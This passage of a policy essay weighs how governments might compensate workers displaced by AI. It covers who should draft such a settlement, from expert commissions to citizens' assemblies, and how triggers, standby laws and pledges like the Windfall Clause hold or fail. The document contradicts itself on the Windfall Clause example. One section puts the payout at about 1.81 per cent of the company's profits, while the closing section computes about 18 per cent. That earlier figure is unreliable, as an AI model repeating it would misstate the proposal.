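The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions were assigned, almost at random, to lenient or strict investigators, and found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The help may also have softened the political reaction. Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that trade-related layoffs lost President George W. Bush votes in 2004, but fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You reached a similar conclusion about Donald Trump's support in 2016.

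These studies can't show what the programme would have done on a larger scale, and places with successful petitions may differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that areas exposed to Chinese imports still moved to the right in presidential elections. The programme had few defenders because it reached so few people. Congress then let it lapse, and the Labor Department has certified no new groups since July 2022.

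Workers would struggle to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI, so a petition system would probably reach even fewer of them. Paying anyone who loses a job or whose earnings fall avoids this problem. The policy costs more because it includes people whom AI did not displace, but recipients can understand the rule.

### Growing output and visible winners

Unlike an ordinary recession, an AI-driven economic shock could raise output while it removes jobs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three groups: workers AI can replace, specialists needed to build it, and people such as nurses and teachers, who use AI but cannot be replaced by it. In the model, the third group's wages rise in line with output. Replaceable workers' wages fall because employers will not pay them more than it costs to have AI do the same task.

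Their equations imply that during this transition the ratio of specialists' wages to replaceable workers' wages grows in proportion to *A* to the power 1/*α*. Here *A* is the productivity of AI production and *α* is the specialists' share in that production. If *α* is one half, doubling *A* quadruples the ratio. The model leaves out unemployment by assuming that everyone finds some job, but it shows how a large loss can occur alongside a larger gain.

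This helps a compensatory argument because the winners are easy to name, and there is enough new output to repay the losers and still leave the winners ahead. But the British experiment suggests that unequal gains alone may not move opinion. AI does not involve conscripting workers, so advocates need to identify what the state has done for the winners, such as giving tax breaks for data centres. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, reports that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting these breaks and charging an excise tax to help affected workers and communities. Government inaction also counted in the experiment, so ministers who foresee windfall profits and decline to tax them would strengthen the case against themselves.

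Companies will contest this on grounds of equal treatment. Michel's (2026) *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, defends letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so Michel does not consider the same rule for machines a subsidy. That argument is reasonable for the deduction alone, but a firm that also deducts the interest on money it borrowed to buy the machines can still receive a subsidy. A tax exemption only for data centres is much easier to call a privilege, and Scheve and Stasavage note that removing a privilege is often the most direct route to fairness.

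People with far less money than the companies will also object. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI production, its profits are at first too small to compensate replaceable workers, so specialists must pay too. Later, profits alone are enough. A government that promises early on that "AI companies will pay for everything" may therefore break that promise. Software architects and engineers will say they earned their pay, and people with pensions invested in technology shares will say they are not rich.

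A government must also decide whether to promise replaceable workers only their old standard of living or an equal share of the gains. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the first promise requires a tax rate on specialists that rises and then falls as the economy grows, while the second requires one that keeps rising. The first is easier to defend to taxpayers, but recipients may come to resent it as everyone else gets richer.

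Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a later stage in which AI can do all essential work. Nearly all income would then go to owners of physical capital such as computing equipment and robots, and they argue that only policies that share this income would lastingly reduce inequality. They also consider the case where foreigners own the AI. Politicians can easily blame a foreign company, but their country may struggle to collect a share of the company's profits.

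Timing also affects fairness. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies pledge to give away part of any enormous future profits. Under the clause's example schedule, a company whose profits equalled 10 per cent of world output would give away about 1.81 per cent of those profits, and by then it might be powerful enough to ignore the pledge. The public could reasonably see such terms as a favour from the companies that gained most.

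### What an income does not replace

Even generous terms may leave people feeling they have lost. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. A third of workers most valued meaning in their job (purpose, learning or contributing to society), 26 per cent pay and benefits, 23 per cent community and 17 per cent status.

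In Jacobs's theory, the payment that would make someone willing to stop working is *M* + (*W* − *N*)/*a*, where *M* is their pay, *W* is the non-monetary value of working, *N* is the non-monetary value of life without the job, and *a* is the value they put on an extra dollar. Replacing only their full wage omits the second term. To measure that term, Jacobs offered workers a guaranteed income in place of their job, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent.

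About three-quarters would leave for their full salary, but a fifth refused even 120 per cent. Refusal was most common among people who valued meaning, at 23 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of those who worked mainly for pay. After adjusting for income, occupation and other factors, Jacobs found that workers who valued meaning wanted 2 to 6 per cent of salary more than those who worked for pay. On a $60,000 salary, that is roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year. It would be easier for a government to pay this than to give people a sense of purpose.

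People who valued status accepted the lowest offers, contrary to the idea that they are the most reluctant to leave their jobs. More than half of them said that with a guaranteed income they would look for other paid work or start a business, so many seem to see the money as a way to gain status elsewhere. If AI closes off those options, the same payment could leave them feeling stuck. This last point is an inference, because Jacobs asked about leaving a job voluntarily, not about being laid off.

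The survey's answers are also hypothetical, its Indian sample is mostly urban and educated, and it measured status with a single question. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind as well as Oxford, and the company supported the survey. Still, he cites earlier research in which welfare payments did not prevent workers harmed by automation from turning to populist parties. This seems to conflict with the findings on Trade Adjustment Assistance. The difference may be that the American programme offered training, and so a way back into work, along with money.

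The payment should therefore come with something that people can do and that others respect, such as a paid apprenticeship, a grant to start a business, or public work in care or repairs at a normal wage. Taking part should be voluntary, because the quarter or so of workers who value their job mainly for the pay may be content with the money, and a compulsory scheme would cost more to run and imply that they are under suspicion.

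### Testing a draft

A ministry can test terms before it publishes them. It should write the draft in two sentences that a newspaper could print, for example: "AI companies will pay an extra tax on profits above a set level. Anyone who loses a job will get most of their old pay for two years and an offer of paid training." It can then test the draft with survey respondents and small discussion groups in five steps.

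1. Check who pays. Ask respondents whether their own household would gain or lose, and compare the answers with official estimates, as Douenne and Fabre did. If most of the winners think they would lose, simplify the tax before spending money on publicity. Include specialists and pension savers if they will end up paying.
2. Check who receives. Describe five real-looking people: a laid-off call centre worker, a graduate with no job offer, a freelancer who has lost clients, a worker on reduced hours, and someone who left a job by choice. Ask whether each should qualify, then see whether the draft law agrees.
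3. Compare the grounds. Give separate random groups the same tax with different reasons: that the rich can afford it, that their gains came from luck, or that the state helped them. A fourth group should see no reason. Detecting a difference of five points between two versions takes about 1,600 people in each group. Use a claim about state help only if officials can name the law or contract.
4. Check what people would see. Draw up a sample payslip, bank statement and company tax notice, and ask people a week later what the payment was called and who funded it. Wherever a cost appears at the till, the benefit needs to be at least as easy to spot.
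5. Hire a sceptic. Ask a business group and a taxpayers' group to write their best attacks and show them to half the sample. In 1871 President Adolphe Thiers helped to defeat a French income tax by arguing that the propertied classes already paid three-quarters of all taxes, and AI companies will have a figure of their own. Prepare a reply with numbers that an independent auditor has checked, and change the terms if the honest reply is that the sceptic is right.

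## Deciding who draws up the plan

Governments can give the job of writing the draft that a ministry tests to a commission of experts, to negotiators for the state, employers and unions, or to an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. AI companies have also started to publish plans. Political scientists have tested whether people accept a decision because they like the result, whoever made it, in which case the choice of who writes the draft would matter less.

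### Procedure against outcome

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, participants said whether they wanted a certain rule, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and then read that officials, councillors or a referendum had decided for or against it. In nine field experiments, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

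The researchers separated the effects with a model of four links. *A* is the effect of the actual procedure on perceived fairness, and *B* is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. *C* is the effect of a welcome outcome on perceived fairness, and *D* is its direct effect on acceptance. The procedure changes acceptance by *A* × *B*, plus any direct effect, and a welcome outcome changes acceptance by *C* × *B* + *D*.

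One experiment, with 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's main station, compared a referendum with a decision by officials. On a scale from 0 to 1, *A* was 0.285 and *B* was 0.378, so the indirect effect, their product, was 0.108. A small negative direct effect reduced the referendum's total effect to 0.097, compared with 0.397 for getting the preferred outcome. On the original seven-point scale, these total effects are about 0.6 and 2.4 points.

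The last experiment asked a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults about a current controversy, local bans on begging. Deciding by referendum instead of by council had a total effect of 0.024, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.416 for a welcome outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a decent democratic government can do little to win acceptance for a hard decision by improving its procedures.

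Most of their participants were secondary-school pupils with little at stake, and the procedures were mostly respectable. Studies also disagree about whether procedure matters on important issues. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found in Switzerland and the United States that procedure made no difference when people cared about the issue. In *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?*, Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues (2016) describe an online experiment in which Germans accepted a popular vote on important issues more readily than a decision by a party or experts, especially if they disliked the result.

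Werner and Marien argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* (2020) that researchers should compare participation with ordinary representative government, not with an ideal. In their 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants always judged a participatory process fairer than a representative one, even when they lost. This contradicts the Swedish study less than it seems to, because Werner and Marien measured perceived fairness. Esaiasson and colleagues agree that procedures affect perceived fairness but doubt that much of the effect extends to acceptance.

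The social licence studies, in which perceived fairness mattered a great deal, are also consistent with this. They asked residents how fairly a mining company had treated them, and some may have reported unfair treatment because they disliked the mine. The residents were also judging a company that people live beside for decades, whereas the Swedish participants judged one decision. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over time, even if they don't persuade people to accept a particular policy.

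A careful process will not make shareholders accept a windfall tax, but it may help a ministry that will have to ask the same public for several difficult things over ten years. The choice of who draws up the plan also matters more directly, because different people write different terms, and the public cares most about the terms.

### Expert commissions

Experts can establish what a scheme costs and whether it would work, and rival parties may both accept their figures. In 2002 Britain set up a Pensions Commission made up of a former head of the main employers' federation, a trade unionist and an academic. It published its evidence a year before its recommendations, which gave people time to argue about the problem. It recommended a later pension age, a more generous state pension and automatic enrolment in workplace pensions. A Labour government passed the laws, and the Conservative-led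 government that followed began automatic enrolment in 2012.

Experts, however, have no budget and no members whose support they can promise. In 2011 a commission under the economist Andrew Dilnot proposed a limit of about £35,000 on what anyone in England should pay towards their own social care. Few politicians attacked the idea, but nobody agreed to pay for it. Parliament legislated for the principle in 2014, and ministers set the limit at £72,000 and then postponed it. A later government chose £86,000 and postponed that, and the next one cancelled the limit in 2024.

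### Negotiation between government, employers and unions

Unions and employers' federations can make commitments on their members' behalf and know what those members will tolerate. Within days of Denmark's lockdown in March 2020, the government, the main union federation and the main employers' federation agreed on a wage subsidy. The state paid 75 per cent of the wages, up to a limit, of salaried staff whom firms sent home instead of dismissing. Employers paid the rest, and the workers gave up five days of leave. Each party could show the people it represented that the others had contributed.

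About two-thirds of Danish employees belong to a union. A much smaller share of American employees do, so American unions could not speak for most of the people an AI shock would hurt. Negotiators can also reach a deal at the expense of people who are not represented, as happened with Germany's coal commission.

The German government created a coal commission in June 2018 to plan the end of coal-fired electricity. *The German Coal Commission* (Litz, Graichen and Peter, 2019) lists 31 members: seven from the mining regions, five from business and industry, five scientists, four from the energy industry, three each from environmental groups, unions and parliament, and one from public administration. The three members of parliament could not vote. Litz had advised one of the commission's four chairs, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

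After a final session of about 21 hours, Germany's coal commission voted 27 to 1 in January 2019 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest, and by 2035 if possible. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German commission proposes coal exit by 2038*, the one vote against came from the representative of villages threatened by lignite mining, who saw no assurance that the villages would survive. Greenpeace voted in favour but recorded its objection to the late date.

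Litz and colleagues estimated that the plan would cost the federal budget 69 to 93 billion euros by 2038. Mining regions would get 40 billion, electricity users 16 to 32 billion, plant owners 5 to 10 billion and coal workers 5 to 7 billion, and the rest would pay for cancelled emission permits. The commission estimated that about 60,000 jobs depended on lignite, so the regional aid alone came to roughly 670,000 euros a job. At that rate, aid for the 3.4 million Americans who would lose work in the first months of the earlier example would cost about 2.3 trillion euros. Germany could spend enough to win near-unanimous support because the affected group was small and taxpayers had no seat of their own on the commission.

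*Why Germany's Coal Compromise Failed to End the Debate* (Research Institute for Sustainability, 2021) summarises interviews that researchers in Potsdam held with 14 of the 28 voting members or their deputies. The researchers found that a small informal group conducted most of the final talks, and that the compromise met with little approval in the regions it paid. David Löw Beer, who led the study, suspects this is because ordinary residents had no part in the compromise. The Swedish experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that many residents did not want to lose the mines.

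The commission could only advise, and the government soon departed from its advice. In January 2020 the federal government, the coal states and the plant owners agreed on a timetable that left most of the decade's remaining lignite closures until 2028 and 2029, although the commission had asked for a steady reduction. The government also planned to let a new coal plant, Datteln 4, start up, although the commission had wanted an agreement with the owner to prevent this. Clean Energy Wire's *Former coal commission members say German government breached landmark exit compromise* reports that one of the commission's chairs and all the environmental groups wrote to Chancellor Angela Merkel that the compromise they had backed would be void unless the government changed its plans. The Öko-Institut, a research body, estimated the extra emissions by 2030 at 40 million tonnes. The economy minister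 replied that the power industry needed time to adjust after closing its last nuclear plants.

According to the European Commission, the closure law kept the coal commission's main ceilings of 30 gigawatts in 2022, 17 in 2030 and none by the end of 2038. In 2022 the government and the energy company RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in North Rhine-Westphalia earlier, by March 2030. The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026) reports that the government may still keep some of those plants on standby until 2033. Moravanský's *Německá vláda plánuje dřívější odklon od uhlí* (2026) reports that it is also considering 2035 instead of 2038 for the whole country.

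Meanwhile, carbon prices and cheap renewable power have driven much of Germany's move away from coal. Collins and Wettengel (2026), in *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*, report that so many plants have left the market voluntarily that capacity is already below the limit for 2029. A compromise on AI and jobs could not rely on market forces to help meet its goals.

### Citizens' assemblies

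An assembly chosen by lot can include the freelancers and jobless graduates whom unions miss, and its members have no organisation to please. The best-known example on a costly policy is France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which President Emmanuel Macron announced in 2019 after the yellow vest protests. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people met to find fair ways of cutting emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

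The members made 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 of them within days, refusing a 4 per cent levy on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the constitution's preamble. His ministers then weakened many of the others:

| Subject | What the convention proposed | What the government or parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | End them where a train takes under 4 hours | Ended them where a train takes under 2.5 hours, with exceptions |
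| Heavy cars | Tax weight above 1,400 kg | Taxed weight above 1,800 kg |
| Constitution | Hold a referendum on adding climate protection | Dropped it when the two chambers could not agree on the wording |
| Dividends | Charge a 4 per cent levy to help pay for the transition | Refused |

By March 2021 the government had adopted about one proposal in ten unchanged, according to a count by the environmental news site Reporterre. The members had reconvened that February to judge the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The rejected dividend levy is the proposal most relevant to an AI shock, because it was the closest to a windfall tax. The members had also avoided a hard question about money, since they did not propose reviving the carbon tax increase that had set off the protests.

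Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded that the convention built consensus among its members but did not win significant support from the wider public. People who took no part had not heard the evidence or made the trade-offs. A public vote may do more than publicity to close that gap. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam compared discussion with direct voting in small groups and found that voting did far more to make participants see a decision as legitimate. Ireland combined discussion with a vote when an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017 and about 66 per cent of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. But an assembly on basic income would be deciding on a tax, which was not at issue in the Irish vote.

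### Plans written by AI companies

Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, makes the case for plans drawn up by companies. He warns readers to expect self-interest, but argues that OpenAI's proposals are more comprehensive than anything politicians have produced and that the company offers them to start a conversation. A company also knows what its systems can do before the public does, and it can pledge its own money.

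In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andrew Hall objects that the companies cannot write the settlement in advance. He argues that Americans have won their major social contracts through conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from Huey Long, the Townsend movement and striking workers. The big sit-down strikes came after the Social Security Act, but the other pressures were real.

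The evidence from other countries is more mixed. Otto von Bismarck gave German workers compulsory health insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889, largely to draw them away from the socialists, and the system outlasted the empire. But Bismarck feared an organised movement, and he could legislate. American employers contributed to the New Deal but did not write it. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, published a plan in 1931 for industry-run pensions and unemployment insurance, and in 1934 he sat on the council that advised Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security. Their role supports Hall's recommendation that companies should supply one input among many.

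Hall also thinks that the public will not regard a company's plan as binding, because the company caused the disruption and wants to keep its position afterwards. He likens such a plan to a settlement offer made before the other side has organised. The Swedish results count somewhat against him, since people forgave a great deal when they liked the outcome, but none of the decision-makers in those experiments stood to profit. In Verasight's poll on the AI wealth fund, Republicans were less keen when the question named Senator Sanders, which suggests that a name can matter. A pollster could easily test this further by presenting the same plan under a company's name, a union's name and no name.

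His remaining objection is that people will demand more than the companies have offered. Once large numbers of people lose their jobs, he expects them to call for bans on AI in some industries, workers' consent before automation and much higher taxes. The Sanders bill already goes well beyond what the companies have suggested.

A workshop in July 2026 gave some support to both sides. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society, describes it in *Planning for More Than One Future*. The organisation and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI, gathered 46 people in Washington. About a third came from industry, including the leading AI companies, and most of the others came from unions and civil society. They worked through two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, hours shrink and incomes become erratic, but headline unemployment changes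 little. In the fast one, jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear.

Small groups revised a list of draft proposals and then voted on the most promising. Those discussing the United States favoured taxing AI wealth, though they could not agree on which tax to use. They also supported wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and public services that do not depend on having a job. Some opposed government stakes in AI companies, so people do not always demand more than they are offered. But many participants worried that even the whole list would not be enough in the fast scenario. Hall makes the same point, but here it was raised with the companies in the room. The workshop showed that unions and AI companies can draft proposals together, but it gave nobody a mandate because the organisers chose the participants and the starting list.

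The British think tank IPPR (2026) wants the government to take the lead. It warned in April that ministers would face a "techlash" unless they showed how AI would benefit most people. It described a coalition already forming around concerns about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety, and around a movement to abandon ChatGPT. Hall, writing about the United States a month later, saw no backlash yet, but he defines backlash more narrowly. If the opponents are as varied as IPPR suggests, no single organisation could bargain for them all, and a private deal between ministers and companies would leave most of them out.

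Hall still wants policies drafted early, because old drafts shape what governments do in a crisis. This makes company plans more important than their legitimacy justifies. If company plans are the only finished drafts when unemployment jumps, a hurried minister will start from them. Ministries, parties, unions and universities therefore need costed drafts of their own. Hall wants the companies to concentrate on publishing data about how people use AI and which jobs it displaces, so that later negotiators understand what they are negotiating.

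### Matching the author to the cost

A government can choose an author by asking who will pay for the measure and whether an organisation can speak for them.

| Who bears the cost | Typical measure | Who should draft it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers, thinly | Longer unemployment benefit, wage insurance | Expert commission whose members the main parties trust | Parties publicly accept the source of the money |
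| Organised employers and workers | Shorter hours, higher payroll contributions | Government, employers and unions | Voting seats for taxpayers and for workers outside unions |
| Most households, visibly | Basic income with a new consumption tax | Citizens' assembly, with independent costings | A referendum or a manifesto pledge |
| A few AI companies | Windfall tax, compulsory equity stake, breakup | Ministry or parliamentary committee | Companies give evidence in public and can go to court, but have no vote |

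Where a measure fits two rows, both safeguards apply. For example, if a windfall tax would hit pension savers, the committee should hear from them as well as from the companies. Whoever drafts the measure, the government should reserve some places for people no organisation represents and choose them by lot.

Hess and Geissel (2016), in a study of local dialogues in Germany, start from the view that such exercises can change policy or amount to window-dressing. Several warning signs appear before the policy is final:

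- The government has not said what it will do with the recommendations, or has promised more than it controls, as Macron did.
- The organisers rule out discussion of who pays.
- The people with most to lose hold one seat in 28, and the others can outvote them without offering them anything.
- A small group settles the final text in private.
- Officials finish drafting the law before the consultation ends.
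- Ministers drop proposals without giving a written reason for each.
- Ministers cite the body's authority for decisions that it did not recommend.
- Nobody can point to a clause that changed because of what participants said.

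## Committing in advance with triggers, standby laws and pledges

No matter who drafts a plan, a later government has to carry it out and may have good reasons not to. President Macron's promise to the French citizens' convention lasted only until his ministers had to write the laws. A trigger, a standby law, a constitutional or treaty rule, or a contract can make an early promise harder to break. Governments and companies have tried all four, and in most of the cases below they weakened or bypassed the commitment once it became burdensome.

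### Why early promises break

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who set out the idea in 1977, gave the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes worth the money, and the government pays. People who expect this ignore the announcement.

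Promises about AI can fail in the same way. Suppose a government attracts data centres by promising not to tax them specially. Once companies have built them, they can't move them, and a special tax becomes an easy way to raise money. If unions accept fast automation in return for a guaranteed income, they lose their main means of enforcing the bargain, because a strike does not threaten an employer who no longer needs their members' labour.

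Elections make advance commitments harder to keep. *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (Weaver, 2011) describes how politicians can pledge to let an unpopular cut happen in the future, then claim credit for stopping it when the date arrives.

A trigger starts a measure automatically when a set condition is met, so its supporters don't have to win a vote in the middle of a crisis. They only have to block attempts to stop it. A standby law does less, since it saves the time needed to draft and pass powers but someone still has to decide to use them. Constitutional and treaty rules increase the number of people who must agree to a change. A contract lets someone outside the government or company sue if it breaks its commitment.

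### Rules that impose losses

Public pensions have the longest record of automatic rules, because governments with ageing populations wanted to cut spending without voting for each cut. Bosworth and Weaver (2011), in *Social Security on Auto-Pilot*, list four ways to undo such a rule without repealing it. Politicians can manipulate the data so that the rule never takes effect, evade it by compensating people in some other way, suspend it temporarily, or erode it through permanent changes to the formula.

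In 1997 the Canadian government and eight of the ten provinces agreed to raise contributions to the Canada Pension Plan from 6 to 9.9 per cent of pay over six years. They also created a default response to later shortfalls. Every three years the chief actuary, who forecasts the plan's finances, would check whether it could fund itself for decades ahead. If it could not, and ministers failed to agree on a remedy, contributions would rise to cover half the gap and pensions would lose their inflation increases for three years.

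The chief actuary, Bernard Dussault, lost his job shortly before the first report was due. He said that finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after early estimates pointed to a rise in contributions of 0.1 per cent of payroll. The government denied any connection. A consultant finished the report with more optimistic assumptions and found a surplus of 0.1 per cent. Later reports caused no such dispute, and by 2011 Canada's rule was still in place and its default had never taken effect.

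In the 1990s five Swedish parties agreed to keep the pension contribution rate fixed and let a formula, which Swedes nicknamed "the brake", reduce pensions when the system's finances worsened. The 2008 financial crisis then reduced the system's reserve funds by 194 billion kronor, more than a fifth. Officials expected the formula to cut the main pension by 3.3 per cent in 2010, an election year. A former finance minister suggested putting 200 billion kronor of general revenue into the system to prevent the cut.

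The five parties refused the money but agreed to average the funds' value over three years, which spread out the cut and also slowed the later recovery. The government also lowered taxes on pensions, so very few pensioners saw their after-tax payments fall. Bosworth and Weaver consider the averaging consistent with the original deal and the tax cut an evasion of it. The five parties had kept their joint working group going after the reform passed, so they could settle the matter there without competing for pensioners' votes.

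German parties had no such arrangement. Helmut Kohl's government passed a "demographic factor" in 1997 that would have lowered pensions as people lived longer. The Social Democrats campaigned against it, won the 1998 election and abolished it. In 2004 they introduced a similar rule called the "sustainability factor", but under pressure from unions and their own left wing they set a floor under pensions. In 2008, a year before an election, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended another deduction for two years, so pensions rose by 1.1 per cent that year instead of 0.46 per cent. In 2018 parliament guaranteed a standard pension of at least 48 per cent of average earnings until 2025, and in December 2025 it extended the guarantee to 2031.

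In 1993 Britain's Conservative government introduced the fuel duty escalator, a rule that raised the tax on petrol and diesel by 3 per cent a year above inflation, partly to reduce emissions. It soon raised the annual increase to 5 per cent, and Labour raised it to 6 per cent in 1997. At that rate the tax would double in real terms in 12 years, and the rule had no ceiling. Labour ended the escalator in November 1999, when tax made up around four-fifths of the pump price. Even so, farmers and lorry drivers blockaded refineries ten months later, and petrol stations across the country ran dry.

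Labour announced a second, gentler escalator in 2009, but the next government scrapped it in 2011 and began an 11-year freeze in fuel duty. In 2022 ministers cut the duty by 5p a litre for one year, then kept extending the cut. Throughout the freeze, official forecasts assumed the duty would rise with inflation, so they repeatedly included revenue that the government then gave up.

A law that imposes losses can survive if the losses arrive slowly enough. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, starting in 2000 and finishing more than two decades later. No later Congress has reversed it. Most of the people affected were young or middle-aged when the law passed, and each age group lost only a little more than the one before. A government responding to an AI shock will rarely be able to wait 17 years, but it could phase in a tax on AI companies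 in the same way.

### Extended Benefits, a trigger that pays people

American states usually pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to add weeks automatically when a state's unemployment is high, so that unemployed people would not have to wait for a new law. Congress has still kept passing temporary programmes. The Congressional Research Service (2003) counted eight since 1958, and more followed in 2008 and 2020.

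The trigger for Extended Benefits is hard to set off. In every state, 13 extra weeks become available when the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers claiming ordinary benefits, reaches 5 per cent and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. States can also adopt a more sensitive trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which provides 13 weeks at 6.5 per cent or 20 weeks at 8 per cent. Only ten states had adopted it before the pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which gives them a reason not to adopt it.

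The look-back, which compares unemployment with its level in earlier years, can end the benefit while unemployment is still high. During the slow recovery from the 2008 crisis, rates were no longer higher than in the two previous years, so Congress allowed a comparison with three. The Christian Science Monitor's *Unemployment benefits 101* reports that states then had to amend their own laws, and that many were about to lose the benefit again because unemployment had stopped rising.

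In 2020 the insured unemployment rate failed as a trigger for extended benefits because a 1980 law had excluded people already receiving them from the count. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happened in Minnesota. As people used up their ordinary benefits and moved onto extensions, the official rate fell to 4.8 per cent, below the threshold, and the extra weeks ended in December. The rate would have been 7.41 per cent if it had included everyone still claiming. More than 25,000 people received the benefit in its last week. The same thing happened in 33 states and territories, where over 300,000 people had been receiving it.

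Congress has often done better by extending unemployment benefits case by case than automatic rules would have. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, simulated 18 automatic trigger designs for 2001 to 2015 and compared them with what Congress did. For the same total cost, Congress's extensions reached people when jobs were scarcer. The automatic designs did worse partly because those that triggered early started paying while unemployment was still low.

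The economists nevertheless see risks in relying on Congress. Its emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the extra weeks of benefits fell from as many as 67 to none. Congress was responding to familiar kinds of recession, and it might act more slowly if output were growing and legislators disagreed about whether AI was to blame.

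### Credit Suisse, a standby plan that nobody used

After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed that shareholders and bondholders should bear the losses when a giant bank fails. Under the main method, called bail-in, a regulator cancels the bank's shares and converts its bonds into new shares, so that the bank reopens with fresh capital. Countries passed laws for this, and regulators wrote a plan for each large bank.

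Swiss and foreign regulators spent months preparing to use the bail-in plan for Credit Suisse. Their valuations implied that a full bail-in would leave the bank with capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, far above what regulators require. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with public liquidity support and a state guarantee against some of the losses. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concludes that the plan was ready to use, but that the Swiss authorities doubted it would restore confidence. Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, thought the plan would have involved less public support than the takeover, according to GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*.

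The plan was also incomplete because Switzerland had not yet passed a law allowing the state to back loans to a bank that reopens after a bail-in. Such a bank may still need to borrow huge sums until its customers return. The government introduced the state backstop by emergency decree in Credit Suisse's last days. The Swiss Parliament's inquiry (2024) blamed the government for hesitating over the backstop and for repeatedly giving large banks more time to comply with new rules. It concluded that with the backstop in place, the authorities could have stepped in during the autumn of 2022 without emergency legislation.

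Preparation still had some value. The Swiss regulator said it would have used the bail-in if the takeover talks had failed, so the government did not depend on a single buyer. But as part of the improvised deal, the regulator wiped out one class of Credit Suisse bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for doing so, and the regulator appealed.

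Ministers facing a similar weekend with an AI company would probably also prefer a private deal to an untried legal procedure. To make the standby law the easier choice, they need to finish every part of it and rehearse it with the officials who would have to sign.

### Constitutions, treaties and contracts

Constitutional rules are harder to change, but they can be changed. Germany wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution in 2009, which limited the federal government's underlying deficit to 0.35 per cent of national income. Parliament used an emergency clause to suspend it during the pandemic. In 2023 the constitutional court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. In March 2025 a two-thirds majority exempted most defence spending and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. The rule had kept the government from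 quietly avoiding the limit and led to an open vote on changing it, but it was loosened once enough parties wanted to spend more.

Treaties depend on the support of their strongest signatory. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay tax of at least 15 per cent wherever they operate. In June 2025, after the United States threatened retaliation, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main enforcement rules. Most leading AI companies are American, so any country hoping to tax them under an international agreement should expect the same pressure.

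Companies can bind themselves by contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the profit-sharing pledge mentioned earlier as a binding agreement, whose main obligations start once a company's profits reach about 1 per cent of world output. Signing early is cheap because profits that large are unlikely. If a company puts the chance at one in a hundred, a promise to give away $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion when it signs. This low expected cost helps directors justify the promise to shareholders, as does the goodwill it may earn from staff, customers and governments.

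The example schedule taxes profits in bands, as income tax does. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent. A company with profits equal to 10 per cent of world output would therefore owe about 1.81 per cent of world output (0.009 plus 1.8), or about 18 per cent of its profits.

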